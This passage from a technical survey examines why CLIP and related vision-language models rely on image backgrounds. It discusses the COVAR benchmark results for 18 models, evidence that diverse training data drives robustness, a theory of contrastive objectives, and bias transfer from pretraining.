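But the method can miss errors caused by a change of background. Suppose that in a picture of a ptarmigan, a white grouse, the bird adds 1.0 to the score for "ptarmigan" and 1.1 to the score for "black grouse", and snow adds another 0.3 to "ptarmigan". The model then answers correctly on snow, where "ptarmigan" scores 1.3, but answers "black grouse" on grass. Because the wrong answer's score comes from the bird and the two species look alike, the method would count this as a confusion between similar species, even though the model fails only because the snow is gone.

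*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the effect of the background more directly by removing it with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. For two of the most robust CLIP models, the gap between the CounterAnimal groups was still about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so something other than the background must explain most of the gap in these models. This result doesn't show what causes the much larger gaps in weaker models.

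### Eighteen models on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that changes one thing at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. They then used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 pictures. For each picture, they made 11 altered versions by changing the object's size or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, cropping or shifting the picture, bringing the total to 396,000.

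When only the backgrounds changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points per class. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and for the water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams. The model often labelled pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was.

The next table gives the accuracy of all 18 models with new backgrounds, and with the object also made smaller. Each accuracy is followed by the percentage of errors that were background-driven. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are later relatives of CLIP.

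| Model | Pretraining data | New background: accuracy | Background errors | Smaller object: accuracy | Background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | OpenAI | 57.6 | 15.3 | 31.8 | 28.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 35.5 |
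| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 31.0 | 33.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| ViT-B/32, 256 px | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 63.2 | 16.2 | 38.2 | 29.4 |
| ViT-H/14, 378 px | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |
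| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 57.5 | 16.5 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8 | 36.0 | 25.6 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 px | WebLI | 64.1 | 19.8 | 37.8 | 36.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 px | WebLI | 64.9 | 20.3 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3 | 25.3 | 36.9 | 42.3 |

Shrinking the object lowered accuracy and raised the share of errors caused by the background for every model. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but barely changed that share. Left-right flips, crops and small shifts had little effect.

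Bigger models were more accurate, but they made background-driven errors about as often. These errors occurred on 7.3% of the pictures with new backgrounds for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 7.5% for its ViT-B/16 and 7.4% for its ViT-L/14. By this measure, the larger models were more accurate because they made fewer errors of other kinds.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that curated data such as DataComp reduces reliance on the background. The table supports this only weakly, because DataComp's ViT-L/14 has a slightly lower share than OpenAI's but its ViT-B/32 has a much higher one.

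COVAR also gives a reason to doubt the low share of background-driven errors on CounterAnimal. ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points when only the background changed, but just 7.5% of the pictures were counted as background-driven errors. Even if none of those errors occurred before the change, they would explain less than a third of the loss. Some of the rest may come from objects damaged by the image generator, but the method probably also misses many errors like the ptarmigan on grass.

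### Diverse data as an explanation

Even if CLIP relies on spurious correlations, it does well on other unusual images. On ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of this difference by changing one part of the training at a time.

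They measured effective robustness, which adjusts for the fact that better ImageNet models usually do better elsewhere too. Let $\beta$ be the curve that predicts an ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 to match these images with their text and another to predict their class labels. The two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

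They then kept a diverse set of images but removed most of the language. They first trained a vision transformer to learn features from about 15 million Flickr photographs without any text, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

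Prompts and contrastive losses did not explain the gains either. More than a hundred prompt variations gave no real improvement, and contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness, so dataset size alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Fang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from more diverse training images.

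This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, and it is consistent with CounterAnimal's finding that the choice of data matters more than its quantity. It concerns unfamiliar kinds of images more than spurious correlations, though one of the tests, ObjectNet, shows objects against random backgrounds.

### Can contrastive training favor the animal?

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) that the training objective matters too. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier trained on labels learns to rely more on the grass than on the cow, because cows vary a lot and grass looks much the same everywhere. Contrastive training also requires the model to distinguish one cow picture from another, which rewards learning how cows vary.

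They prove this for a simple model with linear encoders. Let $y=\pm1$ be the label. The core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature $z_{\text{back}}$ has mean $\mu a$ and little variance, where $a=\pm1$ equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the training images. After contrastive training, the zero-shot score for $y=1$ is roughly

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{back}}.$$

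The core feature gets more weight the more it varies. Xue and colleagues set $\mu=1$. With $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the core feature then contributes 2 on average and a conflicting background subtracts 1. Zero-shot classification correctly labels about 69% of conflicting images, compared with at most a third for a classifier trained on labels.

Wang and colleagues use nearly the same model to prove the opposite, that CLIP fails on conflicting images. The main difference is their larger background feature. At $\mu=1.5$, a conflicting background subtracts $\mu^2=2.25$, which is more than the core adds. So the objective can help unless the background is too prominent.

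Xue and colleagues describe a second benefit of captions. If most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. A caption for a picture of a wolf can correct this by mentioning a bare tree in the background, which the label "wolf" omits.

Both benefits require captions that describe more than the class. Xue and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose background color matched the label in 99.5% of training images. Contrastive training beat label training only when the simulated captions described the particular digit in enough detail. Describing the exact shade of the background made hardly any difference. They also used two sets of captioned photographs to train small networks on top of frozen encoders. Contrastive training gave better effective robustness than label training, and replacing the captions with labels reduced it.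 But the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary images, so they were only about as accurate as the label-trained models on shifted images.

Captions with little detail may explain why other experiments found no benefit from contrastive training. Flickr text such as "A Phone Call at Night" describes little of what a picture shows. Wang and colleagues compared contrastive and label training on colored digits, with captions that gave only the digit and the color. In one setting with two classes, both scored 71.6%. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine objects usually had its own background color. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss was no more robust than full fine-tuning with ERM, even when the captions named the color.

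This account does not easily explain why CLIP's contrastive loss clearly beat ERM in Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, where the captions contained little more than the label.

### Does a probe keep the benefit?

Xue and colleagues expect a linear probe to lose any benefit of the contrastive objective, because the probe is trained on labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* supports this: CLIP's effective robustness fell considerably when a linear layer trained on ImageNet replaced zero-shot classification, even though the encoder stayed frozen. *From What to How* (2025) also found zero-shot CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers. Zero-shot CLIP did worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with pictures that contain text.

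These results concern classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose own correlations can offset any benefit from CLIP's pretraining. A probe trained on ImageNet might still do better than zero-shot CLIP on CounterAnimal, because it would learn the animals from labelled photographs. Testing such probes on both versions of CounterAnimal would show how much of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds comes from the encoder and how much comes from matching images to class names.

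### Biases that pretraining can't fix, and biases it brings

The experiment with tinted ImageNet pictures showed that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct a bias in the task's own data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could get the benefits of both by combining pretraining with methods designed for biased data.

Pretraining can also introduce biases. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) tested this by adding a pattern to a few pretraining images so that the network would associate it with a class. The network could still respond to the pattern after training on a new task, in some settings even when the new task's data had been cleaned of the bias. The study found the same kind of transfer with biases that occur naturally in pretraining data.

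A frozen encoder may be especially prone to this problem. If it represents the planted pattern with the same features as dogs, a probe that uses those features to recognize dogs will also respond to the pattern, even if the probe was trained on clean data. Full fine-tuning could in principle separate the two, but only if the new data include examples that show the difference.
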